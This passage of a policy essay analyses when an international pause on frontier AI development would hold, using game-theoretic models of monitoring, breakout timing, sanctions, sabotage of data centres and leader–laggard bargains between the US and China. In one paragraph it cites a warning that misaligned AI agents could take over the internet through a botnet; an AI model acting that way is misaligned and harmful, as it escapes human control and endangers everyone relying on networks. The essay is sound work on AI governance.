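Gan's example pause lasts 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little time remains before the scheduled restart for a follower to catch up. Slow decisions end cooperation sooner, by eight months if a government needs two months to restart its programme. Unequal stakes also change the date when cooperation ends, and some treaty terms can postpone it.

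Countries that are nearly equal have less time to respond. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, because its own research does not slow as the gap closes. That is shorter than the critical window, so the agreement can't start unless monitoring gets cheaper. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, which makes an agreement possible.

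If the two countries also have equally capable AI, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so cooperation depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If it must equal the progress made in the first 12 months of full-speed development, cooperation can be supported until month 12.4. If the first six months' progress is enough, cooperation can't be supported at any point.

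The baseline assumes a weak follower, whose own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. A real country in second place would probably be stronger, which would bring the date forward. The baseline also fixes the window for catching a cheating leader at 12 months, although a leader's secret programme would benefit from growing compute too. If that window shrinks as it does between equals, the date again moves to month 12.4.

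### How far to trust the date

The result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. A 12-month window is too short from the first day for the government that doubts the danger, whose critical window is about 52 months. In the simulated scenario, where a race carries an 80% risk, the leader is at first unwilling to respond to a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the countries have less to gain from cooperating and the agreement fails almost immediately.

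Another assumption is that a cheat can use the growing stock of compute. If inspectors monitored nearly all declared chips, a secret programme would have to rely on hidden ones. The window would then shrink only if the hidden stock grew or research became more efficient. Plan A estimates that a secret project with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower has similar research strength but needs only a year, largely because it can copy the leader's methods and only has to catch up.

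A follower that cheats to catch up with the leader may not gain much. In Gan's calibration, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader keeps to the pause for the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader after a year and stays ahead for about two more. But the leader then restarts with far more compute and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. It needs only 3.6 months for work that would have taken 18 months at the start of the pause. The follower can't keep up because it has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace.

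If only finishing first matters, this follower has no reason to cheat. Gan acknowledges this and says the game describes a world in which even a temporary lead is valuable.

### When a temporary lead would be decisive

A country with a lead might use it before its rival could recover. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei was describing a loss of control, but a government two years ahead might attack a rival's data centres on purpose.

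A lead could also grow by itself, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. In Gan's calibration, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months at full speed and the second half takes three months. A three-month head start is therefore worth much more near the end of the scale.

AI is doing more of this research. Chan and colleagues report that AI was doing 1% of Anthropic's research and development work largely on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the share of OpenAI's research compute going to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time at choosing what to do next in AI research, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

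It is less clear how much this speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says this is probably an overestimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that saving effort at one stage of research may not shorten the whole development cycle, since training runs, for example, can still take three months or more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that self-improvement might fizzle out, partly because developers can't scale up good feedback and evaluation fast enough.

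Some critics doubt that AI is close to improving itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports Gary Marcus's objection that Anthropic's evidence in June mostly showed faster software engineering under human oversight. The later figure of 26% is a partial answer to his objection, because it covers work that people supervised only at a high level.

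Measurements of AI progress are mixed. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced at a steady 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview gained about 8 points in the two months to April 2026, a rise that had previously taken about six months. The post cautions that the jump may reflect a larger model and might look smaller on independent tests. Still, the leader in Gan's example is only six months ahead, so a single model could double that lead or erase it. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

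Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than new discoveries get harder. Chan and colleagues measure this balance with a number called the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, progress speeds up once AI does all the research. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which imply that progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if nothing else held it back. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace. If catching up also became ten times faster, Gan's 12-month window would shrink to about five weeks.

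These estimates come from limited data and apply to developers with plenty of compute. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI can match top researchers, one frontier company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. A hidden cluster with 1% of those chips could run tens of thousands, but it would have few chips left for testing their ideas. Nobody knows how much this shortage would slow progress, so the time needed for a secret breakout is very uncertain.

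### Acting first out of fear

A country might break an agreement it would rather keep because it fears that its rival is about to break it. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied this problem with nuclear war in mind. In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because they think the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Schelling asked whether small fears grow as each person thinks about what the other fears.

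Two sides' fears of being attacked first don't build on each other if both sides are calm and know the odds. Schelling gives each side a known chance of attacking even when it shouldn't. Neither side chooses to attack if both chances are below a threshold, but both attack if either chance is above it.

The threshold can be low. In the stag-hunt version of Gan's payoffs, each country complies only if it thinks there is less than a 26% chance that the other will race regardless. If country A puts that chance at 27%, it races, and country B races too because it knows that A will.

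Relying on imperfect warnings can make rival countries more afraid of each other. A country that wants to miss fewer breaches has to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to restart by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence. If each country's chance of a mistaken restart is 2% plus half of the other's chance, both chances settle at 4%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, both settle at 20%. A shorter time to respond makes this worse because it leaves less time to investigate an alarm.

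Schelling's remedy was to ensure that neither side could lose by waiting. In an example quoted by Econlib, two duellists who were each sure of living long enough to shoot back would have "no advantage in jumping the gun". In an AI agreement, each country would need to be able to discover a breach late and still recover. A country can therefore make itself safer by helping its rival monitor it. But while missiles hidden in submarines can remain a threat for years, the time available to respond to a secret AI programme may keep shrinking.

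### When both sides understand each other

Rivals can also fight without misunderstanding each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a country that is weak now but expects to become stronger. It would offer concessions to avoid war, but it can't commit to honouring them once it is strong. Its rival knows this and may attack while it is still the stronger side. Powell shows that bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

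If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a patient country attacks when waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Giving up a first strike can also lower that chance, because the other side can then strike first. If war destroys the same share, two equally matched countries can't settle when striking first would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to more than 62.5% and being struck first would lower it by the same amount.

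Both problems could arise when a decisive capability is close. A leader whose response window is shrinking expects to be in a weaker position later, so it may want to leave the agreement early. A country that sees its rival about to automate AI research might attack the rival's data centres. Better inspection wouldn't solve this, and could make it worse by confirming that the shift in power was coming. Powell notes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims.

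Concessions can also shift power. Powell discusses territory that contains a mountain pass, where giving up a little more land suddenly gives the other side a military advantage. Raising a compute cap might have a similar effect if the extra compute let one country automate all of its AI research. Countries can bargain over gradual changes in power, but a large enough jump can lead to war.

This argument is weaker when a race would do more damage. At Gan's baseline, a race destroys 60% of the value of cooperating. If we treat racing like war in Powell's example, no shift in power would be large enough to make a patient country race. For the government that doubts the danger, a race destroys only 23%, and a shift of 29 percentage points would be enough. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the fear of catastrophe also restrains a country that is losing ground.

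Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this theory of war does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection seems strong for AI, because bombing data centres would destroy chips but leave most of the knowledge intact. The rival could then rebuild, and the attacker would face the same problem again.

Winning can also bring benefits that accumulate. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that countries may fight when doing better than a rival today means doing better tomorrow. A settlement lets them share what exists now, but each gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

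Patience can make peace harder. Suppose two countries share 100 a year equally, and each spends 5 of its half on guarding against the other, which leaves it 45. If they fight, they destroy 60% of the first year's value, and each has an even chance of taking what remains and everything in later years, with nobody left to guard against. Each expects 20 in the first year and 50 a year afterwards. Compared with peace, a country that fights expects to be 25 worse off in the first year and 5 better off in every later year. Fighting is worthwhile for a country that values each year at 90% of the year before, but not for one that values it at 80%.

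Repeated dealings usually help countries cooperate because each has more to lose later, but here they make conflict more attractive because the winner never has to deal with its rival again. A decisive lead in AI could have this effect, especially if the agreement required expensive inspections every year. But if fighting in this example also carried a 10% chance of destroying everything, the expected gain in later years would disappear, and fighting would not be worthwhile however patient a country was.

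### Why a decisive lead may be unlikely

All of these arguments are weaker if rivals can quickly copy an advance or defend themselves against it. Chan and colleagues list both possibilities. They cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. They also note that generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because countries would still need time to run experiments and build supply chains.

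A country could lose its incentive to break out even if a breakout would partly succeed. Gan assumes that a breakout gives the cheating country all of the strategic control. If it got less than about 78% and its rival got the rest, it would do better to comply at the baseline. Between 78% and 87.5%, it would still gain by cheating, but its rival would do better to hold back than to restart a dangerous race, so the game is again chicken. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma again only above 87.5%.

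Copying may be slower when an advance is secret. The four-month estimate is for models whose weights or abilities outsiders can examine. A government trying to break out would publish nothing, so its rival might have to rely on spies. Diffusion also helps a follower catch up with a paused leader, so it can shorten the time to respond even as it makes the resulting lead less valuable.

Defences will probably be stronger in some areas than in others. Chan and colleagues think attacks and defences could improve at similar speeds in cybersecurity, but defenders may fall behind in biology because viruses spread by themselves, while vaccines have to be made and distributed. Nuclear weapons also make it hard to turn an AI lead into control over a great power. The leading country would need to find its rival's submarines, disable its missiles or stop its leaders from ordering a launch, and it could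 lose several cities if even a small part of this failed. The rival might still act early if it feared that AI would soon make such an attack possible.

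## Answering a breach, and terms that make cheating pay less

Detecting a breach deters cheating only if the response leaves the cheat worse off. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that even excellent inspection will not deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

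Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed four consequences of a detected breach: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures that restore the situation without the treaty, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because memories are short. He also thought restoration was a weak response, because a cheat could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to show that it would go beyond restoration, even if this meant higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

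Restarting AI development is restoration in Iklé's sense. At the baseline payoffs, it can still deter cheating, because a government that cheats and ends up in a race gets 1.5 less than if it had complied. For the government that doubts the danger, the difference is only 0.6, so Iklé's objection is much stronger.

### Restarting development

The injured country must also prefer to restart. Gan tests this by comparing R with S at the moment of discovery. At the baseline, restarting recovers a half share of control with a 60% chance of survival, which is worth 1.2. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and a risk to the country's survival that subtracts another 0.2. The gain exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so the threat is credible.

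In Gan's high-risk scenario, the threat to respond to a breach becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. Until then, no amount of monitoring can deter the leader's rival from cheating, because the rival knows it would face no response if caught. The parties would need some other protection during that period.

A threat to restart slowly might be more credible than a threat to restart at full speed. In Gan's simulations of a leader facing a racing follower, the leader can stay ahead by using about 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 5% for capability and 25% for safety, the chance of catastrophe is 41%, compared with 80% in a full-speed race. At the baseline payoffs, restarting is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 53%.

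But those figures assume that the follower is weak and that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the capability scale. If both countries continue to the top, the slower restart lowers the risk only from 99% to 86%.

### Sanctions and chip cut-offs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that penalties would have to be very strong, and perhaps apply even to small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but note that few people have made concrete proposals.

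Suppose sanctions lowered the payoff of a country caught cheating by 1.0, on top of its loss from the return to racing, and didn't lower the injured country's payoff. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 22%. Given Gan's catch-up times, cooperation would then last until about month 31 instead of month 18.9.

Sanctions without a restart would have to be much harsher, because the cheat would keep its breakout payoff. With a 32% chance of detection, the sanctions would have to lower its payoff by 2.2. They would also have to last, and a country with a decisive advantage could probably force the others to lift them.

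Iklé doubted that governments would keep sanctions going, because the country harmed by a breach often has other plans that it doesn't want to jeopardise. He also expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Roberts observes that other countries have little interest in punishing a breach that doesn't threaten them, a pattern that recurs in the history of arms treaties.

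Cutting off chips would hinder the cheating itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes a ban on future shipments among the penalties for holding unauthorised chips. But a cheater could keep using the chips it already had. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3. The threat of a cut-off also works only against a country that depends on foreign chips and can still buy them. The United States already restricts sales to China, so it might have to relax those controls before it could threaten to restore them.

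Chips that needed regular permission to operate could stop sooner. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a tamper-resistant processor that could be attached to each AI chip to prove what the chip had done, block forbidden work, or shut the chip down when its licence expired. To prevent abuse, they suggest that the processor accept a licence from any one of several major states. But a cheating state in that group could then license its own chips, which would remove much of the threat of shutdown. Licences might still help when a government reported chips missing, because the government could rebuild confidence by proving that it had let their licences expire.

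### Deterrence by sabotage

A country could also respond by disabling the forbidden project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals will do this to any state that tries to dominate the world with AI, and that the prospect should deter such attempts. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The responses they describe escalate from spying and secret tampering with training to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think burying a data centre would not help much, since it could take three to five times as long to build and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

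Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as the default situation, which needs no treaty, and expect a treaty without any threat of force to fail. But MAIM could also support a slowdown agreement. A country that fears sabotage has a reason to admit inspectors who can show its data centres are harmless. Sabotage also lets the injured side respond to a breach without joining a dangerous race. This could protect an agreement during the first six months of Gan's high-risk scenario.

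An attack may be a weak deterrent, though. If it ends the forbidden project and both countries return to the pause, the cheat loses only the cost of its project. At the baseline payoffs, it gets 1.9, compared with 2.5 for complying and 1.0 in a race. Deterring it would therefore take a 54% chance of detection and twice as much monitoring, more than the countries in Gan's example would pay for. This is close to Iklé's complaint about restoration.

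The injured country might be willing to attack. On the same assumptions, it would prefer sabotage to racing unless it thought the attack had more than a 56% chance of starting a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. The threat is dangerous because it remains credible even when the risk of such a war is high, and more so if the evidence of a breach turns out to be wrong.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this could happen. If AI helps developers fix security flaws and catch intruders, cyberattacks may stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. A government might then strike a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a forbidden model, and risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance, building data centres far from cities, improving cyberattacks so that missiles are unnecessary,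 and perhaps giving countries joint off-switches. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also warns that AI might make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence, so a country could retaliate against the wrong rival. It could also mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues see this deniability as useful because it limits the diplomatic damage, but a country that blames its failure on bad luck doesn't learn that cheating is punished. They argue that everyone should know rivals are ready to sabotage, even if particular attacks stay secret. That could deter cheating, but it would also make every failed training run look suspicious.

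*Preserving security* also points out that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI lie, or how seriously they would take an attack on a data centre. Their reaction would depend partly on how much their armed forces relied on the AI running there. A treaty would help, because a limit on training is much clearer than a ban on seeking dominance. The parties would still have to decide which breaches justified which responses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists this among its open questions, along with who would use back channels to calm a crisis.

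Sabotage can't replace inspection, because a country has to find a project before disabling it. The MIRI agenda notes that the time needed to build a secret data centre matters a lot for this reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to make large data centres less necessary, so they think sabotage could delay progress but not stop it permanently. The delay could still give countries time to cooperate, unless hostility over the sabotage made them less willing to.

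They conclude that cooperation is the safer choice and that racing is in nobody's interest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. After they allow for the dangers of racing, doubts about decisive advantage, and the benefits of deterrence and cooperation, the payoffs become 3, 5, 1 and 0, which is a stag hunt. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter. But the shift to a stag hunt depends partly on cooperation working well, so it can't show that an agreement would survive weak enforcement.

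### Limits on compute and shared safety work

An agreement can also reduce the need for punishment by making cheating less rewarding or compliance more valuable. If both countries froze their compute as well as their training, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking and cooperation would not end after 18.9 months. Both countries would also have fewer idle chips ready for a sudden race if the agreement collapsed.

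Plan A instead lets monitored compute grow, so that hidden compute becomes a smaller share of the total. A freeze helps more if the parties fear that a country might seize its declared chips, while growth helps more if they fear one that relies on a fixed hidden stock. Under either approach, better algorithms can still speed up a secret project.

Safety research can make compliance more valuable. Gan considers a term requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In the simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of 32%. Applying the same cut to the baseline risk under mutual restraint lowers it from 10% to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. The critical window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The term still helps if checking the safety work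 raises monitoring costs by less than 27%.

This works because Gan assumes that the extra safety disappears when someone cheats. In reality, a country would keep what it had learned. If the research also cut the risks of a breakout and a race by 32%, the critical window would rise to 12.6 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start. Both countries would be safer, but the agreement would fail because cheating and racing had become more attractive. Safety research therefore helps the agreement most when its benefits depend on continued cooperation, such as joint testing. The high-risk scenario is an exception, because the countries can't credibly threaten to race there until racing is safer.

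### Smaller steps, reviews and notice

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post, proposes that companies gradually lengthen the gap between major model releases. They might add two weeks to the gap after each release until it reached 12 or 24 weeks, and use the time for safety tests. If one company defected, the others could shorten their gaps again. Release dates are easy to check, and no company would give up much at any one step.

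Dividing a concession into ten equal parts shrinks both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated, so it doesn't by itself change how patient the parties must be for the agreement to hold. Its main advantage is that a small breach is less likely to be decisive. A two-week lead would rarely be enough, though it might be if AI were close to automating its own research.

Gradual steps also take time. Starting from a four-week gap, companies would need ten releases and almost three years to reach 24 weeks. Like other limits on deployment, this one would do little to slow training.

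Regular reviews could shorten inspectors' deadlines as the response window shrinks. A fixed restart date also limits how long a secret programme can run while the leader is paused. In Gan's example, a pause of less than 12 months would end before the follower could catch up, even if nobody detected the breach. The parties could renew the pause after a fresh inspection, though the last-round problem would return as each end date approached.

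A notice period for withdrawal protects the other countries only if it is longer than they need to restart their own AI development. The limits and inspections would also have to stay in force throughout the notice period, or the departing country could use the time to get ahead.

### Giving the first defector the smallest lead

Aarne and Petrie judge designs for an agreement by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race that followed. In their model, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, winning is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race has a probability D of ending in catastrophe and the first defector otherwise wins with probability P, complying is better when

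U × (1 − D) × P < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as P is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, P has to be below 0.56, which leaves little room for a head start. When D is greater than 1 − 1/U, or a third in the first example, even certain victory would not justify defecting. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

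Losing to a rival is probably better than a catastrophe, which makes defection more tempting. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

Their special processors could support two kinds of agreement. In the first, the processors would only prove what each chip had done. Any country could break the rules immediately, but its rivals could respond just as quickly, so the first defector's chance of winning would stay near one half. In the second, the processors would block forbidden work until enough parties signed new rules. A country could then leave only gradually, by making chips without the restrictions, which would give the others time to react.

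A country that secretly found a way around the built-in rules could race while its rivals' chips were still locked, and it might even refuse to sign the update that would unlock them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that verification alone would probably be more stable, provided that countries could detect violations quickly. They make an exception for a breach that could prove decisive within hours, which they consider implausible at present. If verification collapsed, however, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips, which could start a very fast race.

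## Leaders, laggards and who gains from a freeze

Two countries can both want a slowdown and still fail to agree on its terms. A freeze keeps the leader ahead for as long as it lasts, while a slowdown that restricts the leader more lets the laggard narrow the gap. Either side may therefore reject terms that would leave both safer. The terms also affect whether the agreement lasts, since a country that gets little from it has more reason to cheat.

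### What an unequal share does to an agreement

In Gan's main example, each country expects half of the strategic control, even though one is six months ahead. Gan notes that a leader with a head start would probably win more than half in a race. If so, the follower gets less from both complying and racing, but would still gain full control from a successful breakout.

| Leader's share of control | Follower's gain from breaking out instead of complying | Follower's gain from cooperating instead of racing | Critical window (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
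|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.52 | 1.56 | 5.39 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 1.50 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 0.88 | 1.44 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 1.06 | 1.38 | 11.15 | 2.9 |

Raising the leader's share from 50% to 55% shortens the agreement by eight months. The follower becomes harder to deter and will also fund less monitoring. Above about 62%, the agreement can't start, because the critical window is longer than the 12 months available. Above two-thirds, the follower would rather hold back alone than join a race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so the leader could cheat without fear of a response.

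### How large the gaps are now

The United States has a small lead in capability and a large one in compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, puts the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and calls such estimates uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, describes a US lead of a few months in research and a compute advantage of about nine to one. The compute gap between individual laboratories is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

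The compute gap may be growing. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But that comparison leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. Anthropic competes with those companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it is not a neutral source.

A lead measured in months can mean several things. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead refers to and why it should matter more than manufacturing, energy or engineering talent. Governments may also misjudge the size of the lead.

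Based on these figures, the follower seems stronger than the one in Gan's main example, which does its own research at 13% of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a ninth of the leader's compute would work at a third of its pace. With a six-month lag and equal stakes, cooperation would then end between month 2.5 and month 8.0.

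### The argument that democracies can slow only by their lead

In September, Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He argued that slowing by more than that lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Others, including David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that any slowdown would let adversaries catch up.

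Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but the lead is only months. Anthropic's May paper proposes widening it to 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. The company repeated its call for tighter controls in July (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

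The limit is probably looser than Amodei suggests. In Gan's simplified model, a leader that stops completely stays ahead for the length of its lead if the follower copies nothing. It stays ahead 1.4 times as long if copying initially supplies half of the follower's progress, and twice as long if copying initially supplies 80%. A four-month lead could therefore allow a pause of four to eight months, though the leader would have no lead left at the end.

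If the danger ends when the first country completes its AI development, even a pause by one country could help a lot. In Gan's simulations of this case, a leader that stops alone for 12 months and does safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. The main benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%. But if the other country carries on to the same level, the leader's 12-month pause leaves the risk at 94%, and the 24-month mutual pause leaves it at 79%.

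Parrack disputes the limit for a different reason, arguing that the United States could use some of its lead for safety and security and still match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its chips. Slowing down might not even lose much time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. This argument depends on chip controls holding, and it would be weaker if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

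But the same compute advantage gives China a reason to distrust a freeze. An American government with enough compute to slow down without losing its lead could also accelerate very quickly when the agreement ended.

Anthropic says talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead. A larger lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's simplified model, doubling the capability gap lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to about 16. But a larger lead would probably also raise the leader's expected share, which makes the follower harder to deter. If the lead is large enough to make China sign, China might also be unable to hold the United States to the terms.

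### How a freeze looks from China

The Chinese government does not appear to have said publicly what terms it would accept for a freeze. It has called more generally for human control of AI and for an end to American chip controls.

Chinese scholars at Fudan University have raised more specific suspicions about Anthropic's June call for a pause, which came three days after the company filed to go public. They quote an American analyst, Holger Mueller, who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition to protect its position. They also point to a report that the company had sent six engineers to help the US National Security Agency use its model and design offensive cyber operations. They warn that a pause led by companies could become a tool of competition between states and worsen the imbalance in global governance.

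Most of this criticism concerns one company, and some of it comes from Americans, so it is limited evidence of how Beijing would treat an offer from Washington. But a freeze between governments would raise the same suspicion, because the country proposing it would be ahead.

The Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues is more hopeful about cooperation. Xiao argues that treating China only as a rival makes it harder to work on shared risks. Sun, another contributor, expects mutual transparency about strategic capabilities to remain difficult for now. Sun suggests promoting open-source technology and sharing basic algorithms to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Such sharing could be part of a bargain over a freeze, although Sun does not propose this.

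Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. A threat would make refusing worse for China without making the agreement better, so China would have a reason to leave as soon as the threat lost its force.

### Ceilings, ratios and head starts

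Identical limits can affect a leader and a laggard very differently. If both countries advance at half speed, a six-month lead becomes a 12-month lead, because the laggard needs twice as long to reach the leader's current level. If both must stop at the leader's current level, the laggard can keep going until it catches up. A common cap on compute would idle eight-ninths of American chips if it were set at China's current total, and would restrict only the United States if it were set at the American total.

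The parties could instead agree on a ratio, as the naval powers did for battleships between the world wars. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a nine-to-one advantage makes American research three times as fast, and a four-to-one advantage would still make it twice as fast. The United States could therefore give up more than half of its relative advantage in compute and lose only a third of its relative advantage in speed. But the treaty would openly assign China second place, and Salib expects China to refuse that.

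A catch-up allowance would let the laggard continue for a fixed time while the leader waited. In Gan's example, each month of allowance takes a month off the time a secret programme would later need to catch up. The early months help the laggard most. In the simplified model, a three-month allowance closes about 41% of the gap and still leaves the leader nine months to respond. An allowance of more than about five months would leave the leader less time than the critical window, so the agreement would fail unless monitoring became cheaper or the laggard's improved position made it less tempted to cheat.

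Relaxing chip controls is the concession China has asked for most directly. Because compute doubles every six months in Gan's model, doubling the follower's stock has the same effect on its catch-up time as starting the pause six months late. Cooperation can then last only until month 12.9 instead of month 18.9. But more chips could also improve the follower's prospects in a race, which would give it a larger stake in the agreement. If they raised its expected share from 45% to 50%, cooperation would last until month 12.9 instead of month 10.8.

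The chips would be less dangerous in data centres that both countries monitored, though China could still seize them if the agreement collapsed. American supporters of a slowdown have shown little interest in this trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

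### Sharing knowledge so that the laggard stops

A leader could also offer the laggard some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain, which resembles the offer of civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. In each period, two states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery has immediate economic value, and each advance at the frontier has a chance of being transformative AI, which wins the race for the state that finds it.

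Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes. The laggard gets new technology without having to develop it, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents also become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

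Whether the states accept the bargain depends on how many discoveries separate them. In one example, each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative, and losing the race is four times as bad as winning is good. Both states then accept only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. A leader three or more ahead would rather share nothing, because it will probably win anyway.

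Lower stakes don't necessarily help. If the harm from losing is only as large as the benefit from winning, the bargain fails however large or small the gap is, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. If ordinary discoveries have little value, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are very valuable, both states keep racing whatever the gap.

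Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret. The laggard still receives the leader's technology, so it falls no further behind if its secret research fails. The bargain can still hold if transformative AI is many discoveries away, or if accidents are likely or severe. The bargain is therefore least reliable when a decisive advance seems close.

In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader then shares one discovery at regular intervals. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

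A more basic limitation of the bargain as a model for an AI slowdown is that the leader never slows down. It keeps working towards transformative AI and does not share the final discovery. It might take more care with no rival close behind, but the deal does not require it to. The laggard also has to accept certain defeat in return for a supply of older technology.

An offer to share knowledge is worth less if the laggard can already copy it. Anthropic believes that Chinese companies do this on a large scale through distillation. If so, sharing would add little to what they have, and stopping would be a weak punishment. Better security at American laboratories would make their knowledge harder to steal and therefore more valuable in a trade.

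### Whether the leader would keep paying

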